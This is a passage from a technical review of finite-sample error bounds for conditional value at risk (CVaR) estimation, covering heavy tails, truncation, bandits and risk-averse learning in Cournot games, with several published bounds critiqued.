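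So Ĉ − C is positive only if one of two plain averages strays from its mean, and it is at most that deviation. In both cases, the variance of a single value is at most (1−C)/α, and no value can deviate from the mean in the relevant direction by more than (1−C)/α. Applying Bernstein's inequality to each average with a failure probability of δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

Ĉ − C ≤ sqrt(2(1−C)·ln(2/δ)/(αK)) + (1−C)·ln(2/δ)/(3αK)

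With K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.41 in the worst case and 0.12 if C = 0.9. At the same confidence, it is smaller than the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues for every C.

This bound is also smaller than Brown's bound on overestimation whenever Brown's is below 1. Brown's formula is therefore valid for every payoff between 0 and 1, including payoffs with only a few possible values, even though the proof assumed a continuous distribution. There is now little reason to use Brown's formula, since the other bound is smaller.

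### What no method can beat

No estimator could do much better than empirical CVaR, because some payoff distributions with different CVaRs produce very similar samples. Suppose one payoff is 0 with probability 0.05 and another is 0 with probability 0.04, and both are 1 otherwise. At α = 0.05 their CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. An estimate with error below 0.1 therefore distinguishes them, since it is below 0.1 for the first payoff and above 0.1 for the second.

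The number of zeros is the only useful information in the sample. With K = 1,000 observations, the expected numbers of zeros in the two cases are 50 and 40, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 6.2, so the two distributions overlap heavily. Any rule for telling the cases apart needs about 4,600 observations to be wrong at most 5 percent of the time in each case. With 1,000 observations, no method can guarantee an error much below 0.20 with 95 percent confidence, unless the player knows more about the payoff than its limits.

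The same calculation works for any α. The number of zeros has a standard deviation of about sqrt(αK), and each extra zero changes the estimate by 1/(αK), so the unavoidable error is of order 1/sqrt(αK). This matches the bounds with α inside the square root, so only their constants can be improved.

Wang and colleagues use such a pair of payoffs, one equal to zero with probability α and the other with probability slightly less than α, to show that learning to maximise CVaR gets harder as α falls. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) builds a similar pair for the harder problem of estimating CVaR from data collected under a different strategy. Optimising CVaR is no easier than estimating it. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any algorithm that minimises the CVaR of a convex loss to within ε needs on the order of 1/(αε²)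 observations on the hardest problems.

### How many observations each bound needs

For each bound, the table gives the error it allows at K = 1,000 and the number of observations it needs to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Both figures assume α = δ = 0.05 and the least favourable payoff between 0 and 1.

| Bound | Errors covered | Error at K = 1,000 | K for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
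| DKW inequality | both | 0.86 | 74,000 |
| Brown | underestimation | 0.77 | 60,000 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | either side | 0.77 | 60,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | both | above 1 | 41,000 |
| Brown | overestimation | 0.64 | 41,000 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | overestimation | 0.64 | 38,000 |
| Kagrecha and colleagues, no ties | both | 0.53 | 25,000 |
| Bernstein, two averages | overestimation | 0.41 | 15,200 |
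| Bernstein, true quantile | underestimation | 0.37 | 12,400 |
| Minimum for any method | both | 0.20 | 4,600 |

The rows that cover both sides limit the total probability of an error to 5 percent, while the others allow 5 percent for one side alone. The last row allows 5 percent on each side. A player can cover both sides with Bernstein's inequality by giving each of the three averages a failure probability of δ/3. This takes about 16,900 observations, which is less than a quarter of the number required by the DKW bound and less than four times the minimum.

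Part of the remaining gap arises because Bernstein's inequality has to hold at every sample size. Under the normal approximation, about 7,300 observations should keep the error of empirical CVaR within 0.1 in 95 percent of samples for the payoffs that are hardest to estimate.

The Thomas–Learned-Miller bounds look weak in the worst case, but they tighten when the sample is favourable. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which evaluates plans for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, uses both these bounds and Brown's. A player can compute the Thomas–Learned-Miller floor and the Bernstein floor, each with a failure probability of δ/2, and keep the higher one.

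The choice of bound matters more for smaller tails. At α = 0.01, the DKW bound requires about 1.8 million observations, 25 times as many as at α = 0.05. The Bernstein bounds depend only on αK, so they require five times as many, about 76,000 for overestimation. In the largest random games on which Gangwani and Sinha first compared their solvers, K was 500 and α was 0.05. With these values, the Bernstein bound on overestimation for a strategy fixed in advance is 0.59, more than half the range of payoffs.

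## Error bounds for payoffs without known limits

The floors under CVaR for payoffs between 0 and 1 depend on a known worst payoff. Without one, a sample alone can't guarantee anything, because a very rare and very large loss can lower CVaR by any amount and never appear in the data. Take two payoffs at α = 0.05:

- A is always 1, so its CVaR is 1.
- B is also 1, except that with probability one in a million it is a billion lower. Its CVaR is 1 − 10⁻⁶·10⁹/0.05 = −19,999.

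A sample of 1,000 draws from B contains only ones 99.9 percent of the time, which makes it identical to a sample from A. Every error bound for payoffs without known limits therefore assumes something about how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. The player has to justify that assumption from outside knowledge, because the sample can't confirm it.

Bounding the error of a VaR estimate requires no assumption about how heavy the tail is. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) uses the DKW inequality to show that the true α-quantile probably lies between the sample quantiles at levels slightly below and slightly above α.

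### Light and heavy tails

A payoff X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t,

E[exp(t(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2)

A payoff X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if E[exp(t(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every real t. A normal payoff with standard deviation σ satisfies this inequality with equality, and every payoff with known limits satisfies it for some σ. A payoff is sub-exponential with parameters σ and b if the inequality holds whenever |t| is below 1/b. This wider class includes exponential and Poisson payoffs. Both classes have light tails.

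For heavy-tailed payoffs, the usual assumption is only that E[|X|^p] ≤ u for some p > 1, so the variance may be infinite if p < 2. A limit on the mean size of the payoff (p = 1) is not enough. For example, a loss of one million with probability one in a million has a mean of only 1, but it makes CVaR −20 when α = 0.05, and a sample of 1,000 almost never contains it.

The assumptions differ greatly in strength. With σ = b = 1, the probability that a payoff falls 10 or more below its mean is at most about 2·10⁻²² if the payoff is sub-Gaussian and about 7·10⁻⁵ if it is sub-exponential. If we know only that the variance is at most 1, the bound is about 1 percent.

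### Light tails with the plain estimator

Kolla and colleagues bound the chance that empirical CVaR Ĉ is too low, for payoffs with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Their bound is a sum of exponential terms that shrink as K grows. It requires the α-quantile q to be below the mean μ and, in the sub-Gaussian case, σ to be less than (μ − q)/sqrt(2 ln(1/α)).

No payoff meets this last condition. The probability that a sub-Gaussian payoff is at or below q is α, and it is at most exp(−(μ − q)²/(2σ²)), so σ must be at least (μ − q)/sqrt(2 ln(1/α)). The condition for sub-exponential payoffs fails for the same reason.

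A short argument gives a usable bound in the same direction. As with known limits, C − Ĉ is at most 1/α times the amount by which the sample average of the shortfall max(0, q − X) exceeds its mean. The shortfall never changes by more than X does, which makes it sub-Gaussian with parameter at most √2·σ. So, with probability at least 1−δ,

C − Ĉ ≤ (2σ/α)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/K)

With K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 2.2σ. The bound is valid but loose, because the estimate's standard deviation is only about 0.08σ for a normal payoff.

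Prashanth and colleagues bound errors in both directions for light-tailed payoffs with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. They measure the payoff from its mean. For errors ε up to (σ² + q²)/(αb),

P(|Ĉ − C| > ε) ≤ 6·exp(−cKα²ε²/(2(σ² + q²)))

For larger errors, the exponent grows in proportion to ε instead of ε², as it should for a sub-exponential payoff. The constant c depends on the density of the payoff near q, because a sample estimates the quantile poorly where observations are sparse. Players rarely know this density, so they can seldom calculate the bound.

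The density should matter less than this formula implies. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* splits the error of empirical CVaR into the error that would remain if the quantile were known and a remainder from estimating the quantile. If the density near q is positive, the remainder is of order ln(K)/K. If the probability of a payoff within h of q grows like h³, the remainder shrinks more slowly, roughly like K^(−2/3), but still faster than the main error.

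### The Wasserstein route

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, bound the error without using the density. They rely on the fact that the CVaRs of two distributions differ by at most 1/α times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, which for single numbers is the area between the two distribution functions. Existing theorems then bound the probability that the area between the sample's distribution function and the true one is large.

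For a sub-Gaussian payoff the result is

P(|Ĉ − C| > ε) ≤ 2c₁·exp(−c₂Kα²ε²)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on σ. Prashanth and Bhat don't give their values, so the formula shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is. The bound applies to the plain estimator even when payoffs tie, and the same proof covers other risk measures that change smoothly with the Wasserstein distance.

A simple calculation indicates the size. At any payoff x, the average gap between the two distribution functions is at most sqrt(F(x)(1 − F(x))/K). Adding up these gaps over all x gives

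E|Ĉ − C| ≤ (1/(α√K)) · ∫ sqrt(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx

For a normal payoff the integral is about 1.6σ, so with K = 1,000 and α = 0.05 the average error is at most about 1.0σ. The actual average error is about 0.06σ. The bound is loose because the area includes gaps among good payoffs, which don't affect CVaR.

The integral is finite if E[|X|^β] is finite for some β above 2, and Prashanth and Bhat make the same assumption for heavy tails. The DKW argument from the previous section fails here because it multiplies the largest gap between the empirical and true distribution functions by the range of payoffs, which is now infinite.

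Their bound for sub-exponential payoffs needs a correction because it has ε² in the exponent however large the error ε is. With a single observation of an exponentially distributed loss, the chance of a very large error falls only like e^(−ε), much more slowly than the bound implies. The form that Prashanth and colleagues use for large errors avoids this problem.

### When one loss decides the estimate

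With heavy tails, a single observation can cause a large error in the plain estimator. An observation αKε below the quantile lowers the estimate by about ε. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is x⁻³. With K = 1,000 and α = 0.05, one loss of 100 lowers the estimate by about 2, and about one sample in 1,000 contains a loss that large. With K = 10,000, the loss has to be 1,000 for the same effect, and about one sample in 100,000 contains one. The probability falls like K⁻², which is slower than any exponential bound.

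Prashanth and Bhat's bound for heavy tails includes a term of this kind, K·(αKε)^(−β′) with β′ slightly below β, but only for errors ε above 1/α. The example shows that the bound also needs this term for smaller errors.

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* has a similar problem. It assumes that losses are non-negative and that the mean of their p-th power is at most u, with p between 1 and 2. It then states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the plain estimate of CVaR is too low by at most

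(2/α)·u^(1/p)·(ln(2/δ)/K)^(1−1/p)

This bound can't be right for the plain estimator. Suppose a payoff is 0 except for a loss of 6,000 with probability two in a million. It satisfies the assumption with p = 1.5 and u = 1, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −0.24. About one in every 500 samples of size 1,000 contains the loss, and the estimate is then −120 or lower. Under the bound, an error above 7.9 should occur in at most one in every 1,000 such samples. The proof ends by citing known results, but results this strong hold for truncated averages, not plain ones.

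### Truncation

Truncation limits the influence of any single observation by discarding or capping losses beyond a cut-off B. A low cut-off removes real losses, which biases the estimate. A high cut-off lets rare losses through, which makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. If the shortfall has a mean p-th power of at most u, with p between 1 and 2, the error at a fixed threshold has two parts:

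- The bias is at most u/(αB^(p−1)).
- By Bernstein's inequality, the random error is at most (1/α)·[sqrt(2uB^(2−p)·ln(1/δ)/K) + B·ln(1/δ)/(3K)] with probability at least 1−δ.

Setting B = (uK/ln(1/δ))^(1/p) makes all the terms shrink at the same rate. The table uses p = 1.5, u = 1, K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, for which the formula gives a cut-off of 48.

| Cut-off B | Bias, at most | Random error, at most | Total |
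|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 48 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 17.3 | 18.2 |

Prashanth and colleagues use a version of this cut-off that rises through the sample. They discard the i-th observation if its loss exceeds (u·i/ln(1/δ))^(1/p). In the example, the cut-off is about 0.5 for the first observation and 48 for the last, so the same data in a different order can give a different estimate. The player must also choose δ before computing anything. The error is then of order

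(1/α)·u^(1/p)·(ln(1/δ)/K)^(1−1/p)

plus a term for the error in the quantile, which again depends on the density near it.

Heavier tails require more data for the same reduction in error. Halving the error takes 4 times as many observations if p = 2, 8 times if p = 1.5 and about 2,000 times if p = 1.1.

No estimator can improve on this rate in general. For example, let p = 2, u = 1 and K = 1,000, and consider a payoff that is −31.6 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.05 its CVaR is −0.63, but 37 percent of samples contain only zeros, just as they would if the payoff were always 0. The factor 1/α is also unavoidable here, whereas with known limits the error is only of order 1/sqrt(αK), because a very rare loss cannot be large enough to change the CVaR much.

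*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* also analyses a truncated estimator and obtains the same rate in K. The estimator caps every loss at (uK)^(1/p), which doesn't depend on δ or on the order of the data. However, at high confidence its error bound grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) instead of a smaller power of ln(1/δ). For observations whose dependence on one another weakens as the time between them grows, the paper's bounds replace K with K/ln(K).

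Truncation removes only losses, so its bias always makes a payoff look safer than it is. A cautious player should subtract the maximum bias from the estimate, which requires a reliable value of u. If the true u is larger than the player assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

The table compares what each method requires. The error column leaves out constants.

| Source | Assumption | Estimator | Error | Needed in advance |
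|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolla and colleagues | light tail, plus a condition no payoff meets | plain | no usable bound | σ, density near q |
| Prashanth and colleagues | light tail, continuous | plain | (1/α)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/K) | σ, b, q, density near q |
| Prashanth and Bhat | sub-Gaussian | plain | (1/α)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/K) | σ |
| Prashanth and colleagues | p from 1 to 2, continuous | truncated | (1/α)·(ln(1/δ)/K)^(1−1/p) | p, u, density near q |
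| *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* | p from 1 to 2, losses non-negative | truncated | (1/α)·ln(1/δ)·K^(−(1−1/p)) | p, u |

### Corrupted observations

Truncation also helps when some of the data are false. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* considers an adversary who replaces a fraction η of the observations, with η below one half, without knowing how the player will shuffle them. The player shuffles the sample, splits it into blocks as in Bartl and Eckstein's method, caps the shortfalls and averages them within each block. The median of the block averages then replaces the ordinary average in the variational formula, and the player picks the best threshold as usual. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is at most

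(1/α)·u^(1/p)·[K^(−(1−1/p)) + η^(1−1/p)]

The second term doesn't shrink as K grows, and no method can remove it. Suppose a payoff is 0, except for a loss of 10 with probability 0.01, so that p = 2 and u = 1. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −2. In about half of all samples, at most 1 percent of the observations are losses. In those samples, an adversary who can change 1 percent of the data can turn every loss into a zero, which makes the payoff look safe.

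### Samples from a substitute distribution

The version of the Thomas–Learned-Miller floor by Pariente and Indelman also works with payoffs from a simulator whose distribution function is within ε of the real one. Sampling adds its own gap, so the total is

ε′ = ε + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2K))

If the worst possible payoff is a and ε′ is below α, then with probability at least 1−δ

C ≥ (1 − ε′/α)·Ĉ_{α−ε′} + (ε′/α)·a

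Here C is the CVaR of the real payoff, and Ĉ_{α−ε′} is empirical CVaR at level α − ε′, computed from the simulated payoffs.

Suppose the simulated payoffs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the worst possible payoff is 0, and α = δ = 0.05. If ε = 0.01, the lower bound on CVaR is 0.01 with 1,000 simulated payoffs and 0.28 with 10,000. More simulation cannot raise it above 0.41, although the simulated CVaR is 0.51. If ε is 0.05 or more, the bound is 0, the worst possible payoff.

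Pariente and Indelman tested the method by replacing a mixture of five normal distributions with a single normal distribution, with both cut off at −1 and 1. Sampling from the substitute was about 3.6 times as fast, and the whole calculation, including the bounds, was about 3.2 times as fast. But they found ε by simulating both distributions, including the slower one, so the method saves time mainly when the player can measure ε once and reuse it for many decisions.

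When the worst payoff is unknown, a small gap between distribution functions does not guarantee a small gap in CVaR. The distribution functions of payoffs A and B at the start of this section never differ by more than one in a million, but their CVaRs differ by 20,000. Pariente and Indelman also let the permitted gap between distribution functions vary with the payoff. If that gap shrinks quickly enough towards very low payoffs, the lower bound on CVaR stays finite even if the worst payoff is unknown.

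The Wasserstein distance can also be used to bound the gap between the simulated and real CVaR. If the simulated and real distributions are within a distance of 0.02, their CVaRs at α = 0.05 differ by at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, even if the payoffs have no known limits. The player then adds a bound on the sampling error of the simulated CVaR, chosen to suit the tail of the simulated distribution.

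## Learning by repeated play

Many players collect their data by playing, so with each play they receive a payoff and learn something about its distribution. Gangwani and Sinha compute an equilibrium from one fixed data set, whereas the players in this section change how they play as the data arrive.

### Finding the best option with a fixed number of tries

Suppose a single player has M options with unknown payoff distributions and may try them n times in total before committing to one. Trying every option equally often wastes tries on options that soon look bad. Prashanth and colleagues adapt successive rejects, an existing algorithm for finding the option with the best mean, and rank the options by CVaR instead:

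1. Set L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).
2. In phase k, try each remaining option until it has (n − M)/(L·(M + 1 − k)) observations, rounded up.
3. Compute each remaining option's empirical CVaR from all its observations so far, and drop the option with the lowest.
4. Continue until one option remains, after M − 1 phases.

With 4 options and 1,000 tries, the option dropped first gets 158 tries, the next gets 210, and the last two get 315 each. At α = 0.05, the player drops the first option based on about 8 tail observations per option and makes the final choice based on about 16. If the example gamble is one of the last two, its estimated CVaR has a standard deviation of about 53, so the player would often drop the other option even if its CVaR were better by 30.

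Prashanth and colleagues leave the fractional weight out of their estimator, but this does not change the order of the estimates unless observations tie. The remaining options all have the same number of observations, so the missing weight scales every estimate by the same factor.

For continuous payoffs with light tails, the chance of ending with the wrong option falls exponentially in n:

P(wrong option) ≤ 8M(M − 1)·exp(−α·g·(n − M)/(H·L))

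H measures how hard the options are to tell apart. If Δ_i is the gap in CVaR between the best option and the i-th best, H is the largest value of i/min(Δ_i/2, Δ_i²/4) for i from 2 to M. With gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the three values are 800, 300 and 100, so the option closest to the best determines H. The number g depends on the payoff distributions, including the density near the quantile. The published theorem has a leading factor of 4M(M − 1) and uses the largest g among the options, but the proof supports only 8M(M − 1) and the smallest g.

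For small α, g shrinks in proportion to α, so the required number of tries grows like 1/α². When payoffs have known limits, the Bernstein bounds reduce this growth to 1/α. A player who knows neither g nor the gaps can't use the formula to decide how many tries are enough.

The alternative is to fix the confidence and let the number of tries vary. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025) do this in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* for payoffs between 0 and 1. They use entropic value at risk, a coherent measure that is never higher than CVaR at the same level. Their algorithm stops once the evidence reaches the chosen confidence. As the permitted error probability goes to zero, the average number of tries matches the lowest any method could achieve.

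### The gradient of CVaR

A firm that sets a price or a quantity has a continuous range of options and can't try each one. It can instead improve its choice in small steps, which requires the gradient of CVaR, meaning how fast CVaR changes with the choice. If the payoff X has a continuous distribution, the gradient is

(1/α)·E[gradient of X, counted only when X ≤ VaR]

VaR also moves when the choice changes, but this adds nothing, because the variational formula is flat at its best threshold.

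To estimate the gradient from n observations, the player adds up the payoff gradients of the observations at or below the estimated VaR and divides by αn. This estimate is biased because the player uses the same observations to estimate the VaR.

A Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, shows the size of the bias. Firm i produces x_i and receives

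(2 − x₁ − x₂)·x_i − 0.2·x_i − ξ_i·x_i − 1

where ξ_i is a random cost spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst payoffs are those with the highest ξ_i, and over the worst fraction α the average cost is 1 − α/2. At α = 0.4 this is 0.8. A firm with ten observations uses the four highest costs, whose average has an expected value of only 0.773. If the sample contains too few high costs, the firm counts some middling ones as part of the tail, and if it contains too many, the firm leaves some out. These errors don't cancel, so on average the firm underestimates its bad-case cost and produces slightly too much. The bias is (1 − α)/(2(n + 1)) when αn is whole.

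The gradient estimate in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on learning equilibria counts every observation at the cut-off in full, which adds a further error in small samples. With one observation and α = 0.4, the estimate is the plain gradient divided by 0.4, which is 2.5 times the correct value. The excess is at most a fraction 1/(αn), so it shrinks as the number of observations, n, grows.

A different formula applies when the choice changes the probabilities of the outcomes instead of their values. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, show that the gradient of CVaR is the average, over outcomes X at or below VaR, of (X − VaR) times the gradient of the outcome's log-probability. Since X − VaR is negative in the tail, following the gradient makes bad outcomes less likely, especially the worst ones. The estimate's bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but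 if VaR is left out of the formula, the estimate stays wrong however large the sample is. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) uses the same estimator to reduce the gap between the mean and CVaR.

Like empirical CVaR, the estimate is very noisy for small α. Tamar and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling bad outcomes more often than they occur and then correcting the weights. In a game, a player who used this method to adjust a mixed strategy would be maximising the CVaR of the whole lottery. Mixing never gives a higher value of this measure than the best single action does, so the steps would generally lead to a single action.

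### Players who see only their own payoffs

A firm often can't observe its rivals' output or compute its own gradient, and sees only what it earns. Wang, Shen and Zavlanos (2022), in *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games*, give an algorithm for this case. It assumes that payoffs have known limits, change at a bounded rate with the actions, and are concave in the player's own action in every state. The play consists of T episodes, and in each one:

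1. Every player moves their action by a small distance h in a random direction.
2. All players repeat these actions for a set number of plays.
3. Each player computes the empirical CVaR of their own payoffs from those plays.
4. Each player multiplies this CVaR by the direction and by d/h, where d is the number of quantities they choose, and treats the result as the gradient.
5. Each player takes a small step along this gradient from the original action, staying far enough inside the permitted range for the next random move.

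With a single quantity x, the direction is up or down with equal probability. The gradient estimate is CVaR(x + h)/h if the direction is up and −CVaR(x − h)/h if it is down. The average of the two is the slope of CVaR between x − h and x + h. A single estimate can be far from this slope because it divides the whole CVaR by h, which is small.

If payoffs lie between −U and U, the number of plays in episode t is

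n_t = b·U²·(T − t + 1)^a, rounded up

where a and b are constants between 0 and 1. Everyone must know the schedule in advance so that all players switch actions together. With b·U² = 1, a = 0.5 and 10,000 episodes, there are 100 plays in the first episode, 1 in the last and about 670,000 altogether.

Regret is the total CVaR that the best fixed action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus what the player earned. With high probability, and apart from logarithms, it is at most of order

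α^(−1/2)·T^(1 − a/4)

Average regret per episode therefore goes to zero, but slowly, because the formula is in terms of episodes and not the plays within them. Even with *a* close to 1, halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many episodes, which means about 256 times as many plays.

The falling schedule also leaves the last episodes with only one play each. Empirical CVaR is then just that play's payoff, and its expected value is the mean, so players in these episodes are adjusting their actions to maximise the mean. The theorem still holds because the number of such episodes doesn't grow with T. Its bound depends only on the sum of the estimation errors, so a rising schedule would give the same guarantee and put the most accurate estimates at the end.

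Low regret doesn't imply that the players reach an equilibrium. Their actions may keep changing, and the record of play then resembles only a weak kind of correlated equilibrium, in which a player must decide whether to deviate before hearing the recommendation.

### The first Cournot experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the 2022 algorithm on the Cournot game above, with a fixed unit cost of 0.1 instead of 0.2. One firm had α = 0.5 and the other α = 0.3. They compared the basic algorithm with two variants over 20 runs each:

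- Sample reuse pools the payoffs from the current and previous episodes. The experiment switched this on after 15,000 episodes, when each episode had three plays or fewer.
- Residual feedback subtracts the previous episode's CVaR estimate from the current one before multiplying by the direction. The average of the gradient estimate stays the same, because the direction is independent of the earlier episode, but its variance falls.

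All three versions reached the same CVaR values, but both variants did so faster, and residual feedback had almost no variation between runs. The regret bound for residual feedback depends on T in the same way, but it contains the sum of 1/α² over the players instead of α^(−1/2). Lowering every player's α from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the sum by 100 and α^(−1/2) by about 3.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) combine the two ideas in *A Zeroth-Order Momentum Method for Risk-Averse Online Convex Games*. Their method also keeps a running estimate of the payoff distribution that gives old observations steadily less weight. In 20 runs of a similar Cournot game, it converged faster than the earlier methods, though its guaranteed rate is the same. The experiment used a weight of 0.5 on the previous estimate, while the theorem requires this weight to shrink to zero as T grows.

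These experiments provide little evidence about very cautious players. With three plays and α = 0.3, empirical CVaR is the lowest payoff observed, and the firm's estimate of its bad-case cost averages 0.75, while the true value is 0.85. At α = 0.05 the true value is 0.975, but the estimate would still average 0.75. A firm at that level needs 20 plays per episode to have one full observation in the tail.

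Wang and colleagues checked convergence to equilibrium only for firms that maximise the mean, whose actions settled near the equilibrium of 0.467 each. They say the equilibrium of a risk-averse game is typically hard to calculate, but it is easy here because CVaR only replaces the average random cost with 1 − α/2. At equilibrium, the firm with α = 0.5 should produce about 0.417 and the firm with α = 0.3 about 0.317.

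### Convergence to equilibrium

The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium for players with more information. Each player knows their own payoff function, sees everyone's past actions and observes one new draw of the state per episode. The player can therefore calculate the payoff each state seen so far would give at the current actions. By episode t, the player has t up-to-date observations and uses them to estimate VaR and the CVaR gradient before taking a step.

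The proof requires the game to be strongly monotone. Write v_i(x) for the gradient of player i's CVaR with respect to their own action when the action profile is x. The game is strongly monotone if, for some m > 0 and all profiles x and x′,

Σ_i (v_i(x) − v_i(x′))·(x_i − x_i′) ≤ −m·‖x − x′‖²

A strongly monotone game has exactly one equilibrium, and following the gradients leads the players to it from any starting point. Wang and colleagues guarantee strong monotonicity at every α by assuming that each payoff is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the state and the player's own action, and is concave in that action. The second depends on everyone's actions but not on the state, and is strongly monotone by itself. Because CVaR is translation equivariant, the second part comes out of it unchanged. The CVaR of the first part is concave, so adding it preserves strong monotonicity. The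 Cournot game fits this description with m = 1.

The bound on the gradient error has three steps:

1. By the DKW inequality, the estimated distribution function at episode t is within about 1/√t of the true one.
2. If the payoff density is never below some p > 0, the error in VaR is at most about 1/(p√t).
3. A misplaced VaR wrongly includes or excludes outcomes whose probability is proportional to that error. Dividing by α gives a gradient error of order 1/(αp√t).

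Since 1/√1 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, the accumulated error is of order √T/(αp). The average squared distance from equilibrium over the T episodes therefore falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This does not guarantee that the final action is close to equilibrium. The bound also contains the sum of 1/α² over the players, so lowering every α from 0.5 to 0.05 can require 10,000 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

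Step 1 of the proof has a gap. The DKW inequality requires an action fixed before the data arrive, but the player reuses earlier draws, and the current action depends on them. The gap doesn't affect the result in the Cournot game, because a higher ξ_i lowers the payoff at every positive quantity, so one bound on the distribution of ξ_i covers all actions. Other games would need a bound that holds uniformly over actions.

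The experiment used the Cournot game with CVaR levels of 0.4 and 0.8 for the two firms. The table compares its equilibrium with the equilibrium when both firms maximise their mean payoff. Payoffs exclude the fixed cost of 1, and each firm's CVaR is computed at its own level.

| | Quantity | Mean payoff | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with α = 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.151 | 0.071 |
| The same firm if both maximise the mean | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.058 |
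| Firm with α = 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| The same firm if both maximise the mean | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.144 |

Caution works like a higher unit cost. The more cautious firm sells less, and its rival, though slightly cautious, produces more than a mean-maximiser would. Both firms have a higher CVaR than in the other equilibrium because total output is lower and the price is higher.

Over 20 runs, the gradient method came closer to the equilibrium than the momentum method, which uses only payoffs. A version that used the exact VaR did better still, but its advantage shrank as observations accumulated.

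### Games without strong monotonicity

Strong monotonicity can disappear when players become more cautious. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the state multiplies both players' actions. With its constants set to 1, player i receives

x_i·(1 − x_i − x_j) − (4/3)·ξ_i·x_i·x_j

where x_j is the other player's action and ξ_i is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The CVaR is x_i·(1 − x_i − c·x_j), where c = 7/3 − 2α/3, so a more cautious player loses more from the other's output.

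- At α = 1 the game is strongly monotone with m = 1/3 (the paper gives a larger value), and both players choose 3/11 in equilibrium.
- At α = 0.5 every pair of quantities that adds up to 1/2 is an equilibrium.
- Below 0.5 there are three equilibria. Either player may produce 1/2 while the other produces nothing, or both may produce the same amount. Small steps along the gradients lead away from equal production, so the outcome depends on where the players start.

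*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) notes that most convergence results for gradient methods rely on strong monotonicity, and studies a weaker condition that allows several equilibria. The example meets this weaker condition at α = 0.5 but not at smaller α. Mazumdar and colleagues need no condition on the payoffs, but their learning result requires a risk measure smoother than CVaR.

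Penalizing players for moving away from a reference strategy can also restore strong monotonicity. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) does this in a two-player game for fine-tuning language models. Each player's strategy is a distribution over responses, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the opponent's. Players are averse to the risk from the opponent's random choice. The game is strongly monotone if the penalty is large enough relative to the effect of risk aversion. For a given penalty, the guarantee covers CVaR only when α is above a threshold, because CVaR can be up to 1/α times as sensitive as the mean to a change in the opponent's strategy.

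Horwitz and colleagues also show that when each learning step uses m observations, the bias in the risk estimate leaves an error of order 1/m that further steps don't remove. They add a second, faster process that estimates the bias and subtracts it. In a simulation with m = 15 and a different risk measure, this correction cut the remaining squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to about 2·10⁻⁶. By m = 130 the two methods performed nearly equally.

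For CVaR, they state that the remaining bias is zero when players use the variational formula. This is true only if players fix the threshold before the observations arrive, because choosing the best threshold for each batch brings back the bias of empirical CVaR.

In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026), players learn the distribution of one another's private types as they play. One risk measure applies to their uncertainty about that distribution and another, which may be CVaR, to the remaining randomness. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) studies learners whose level of caution, set by α, changes over time.
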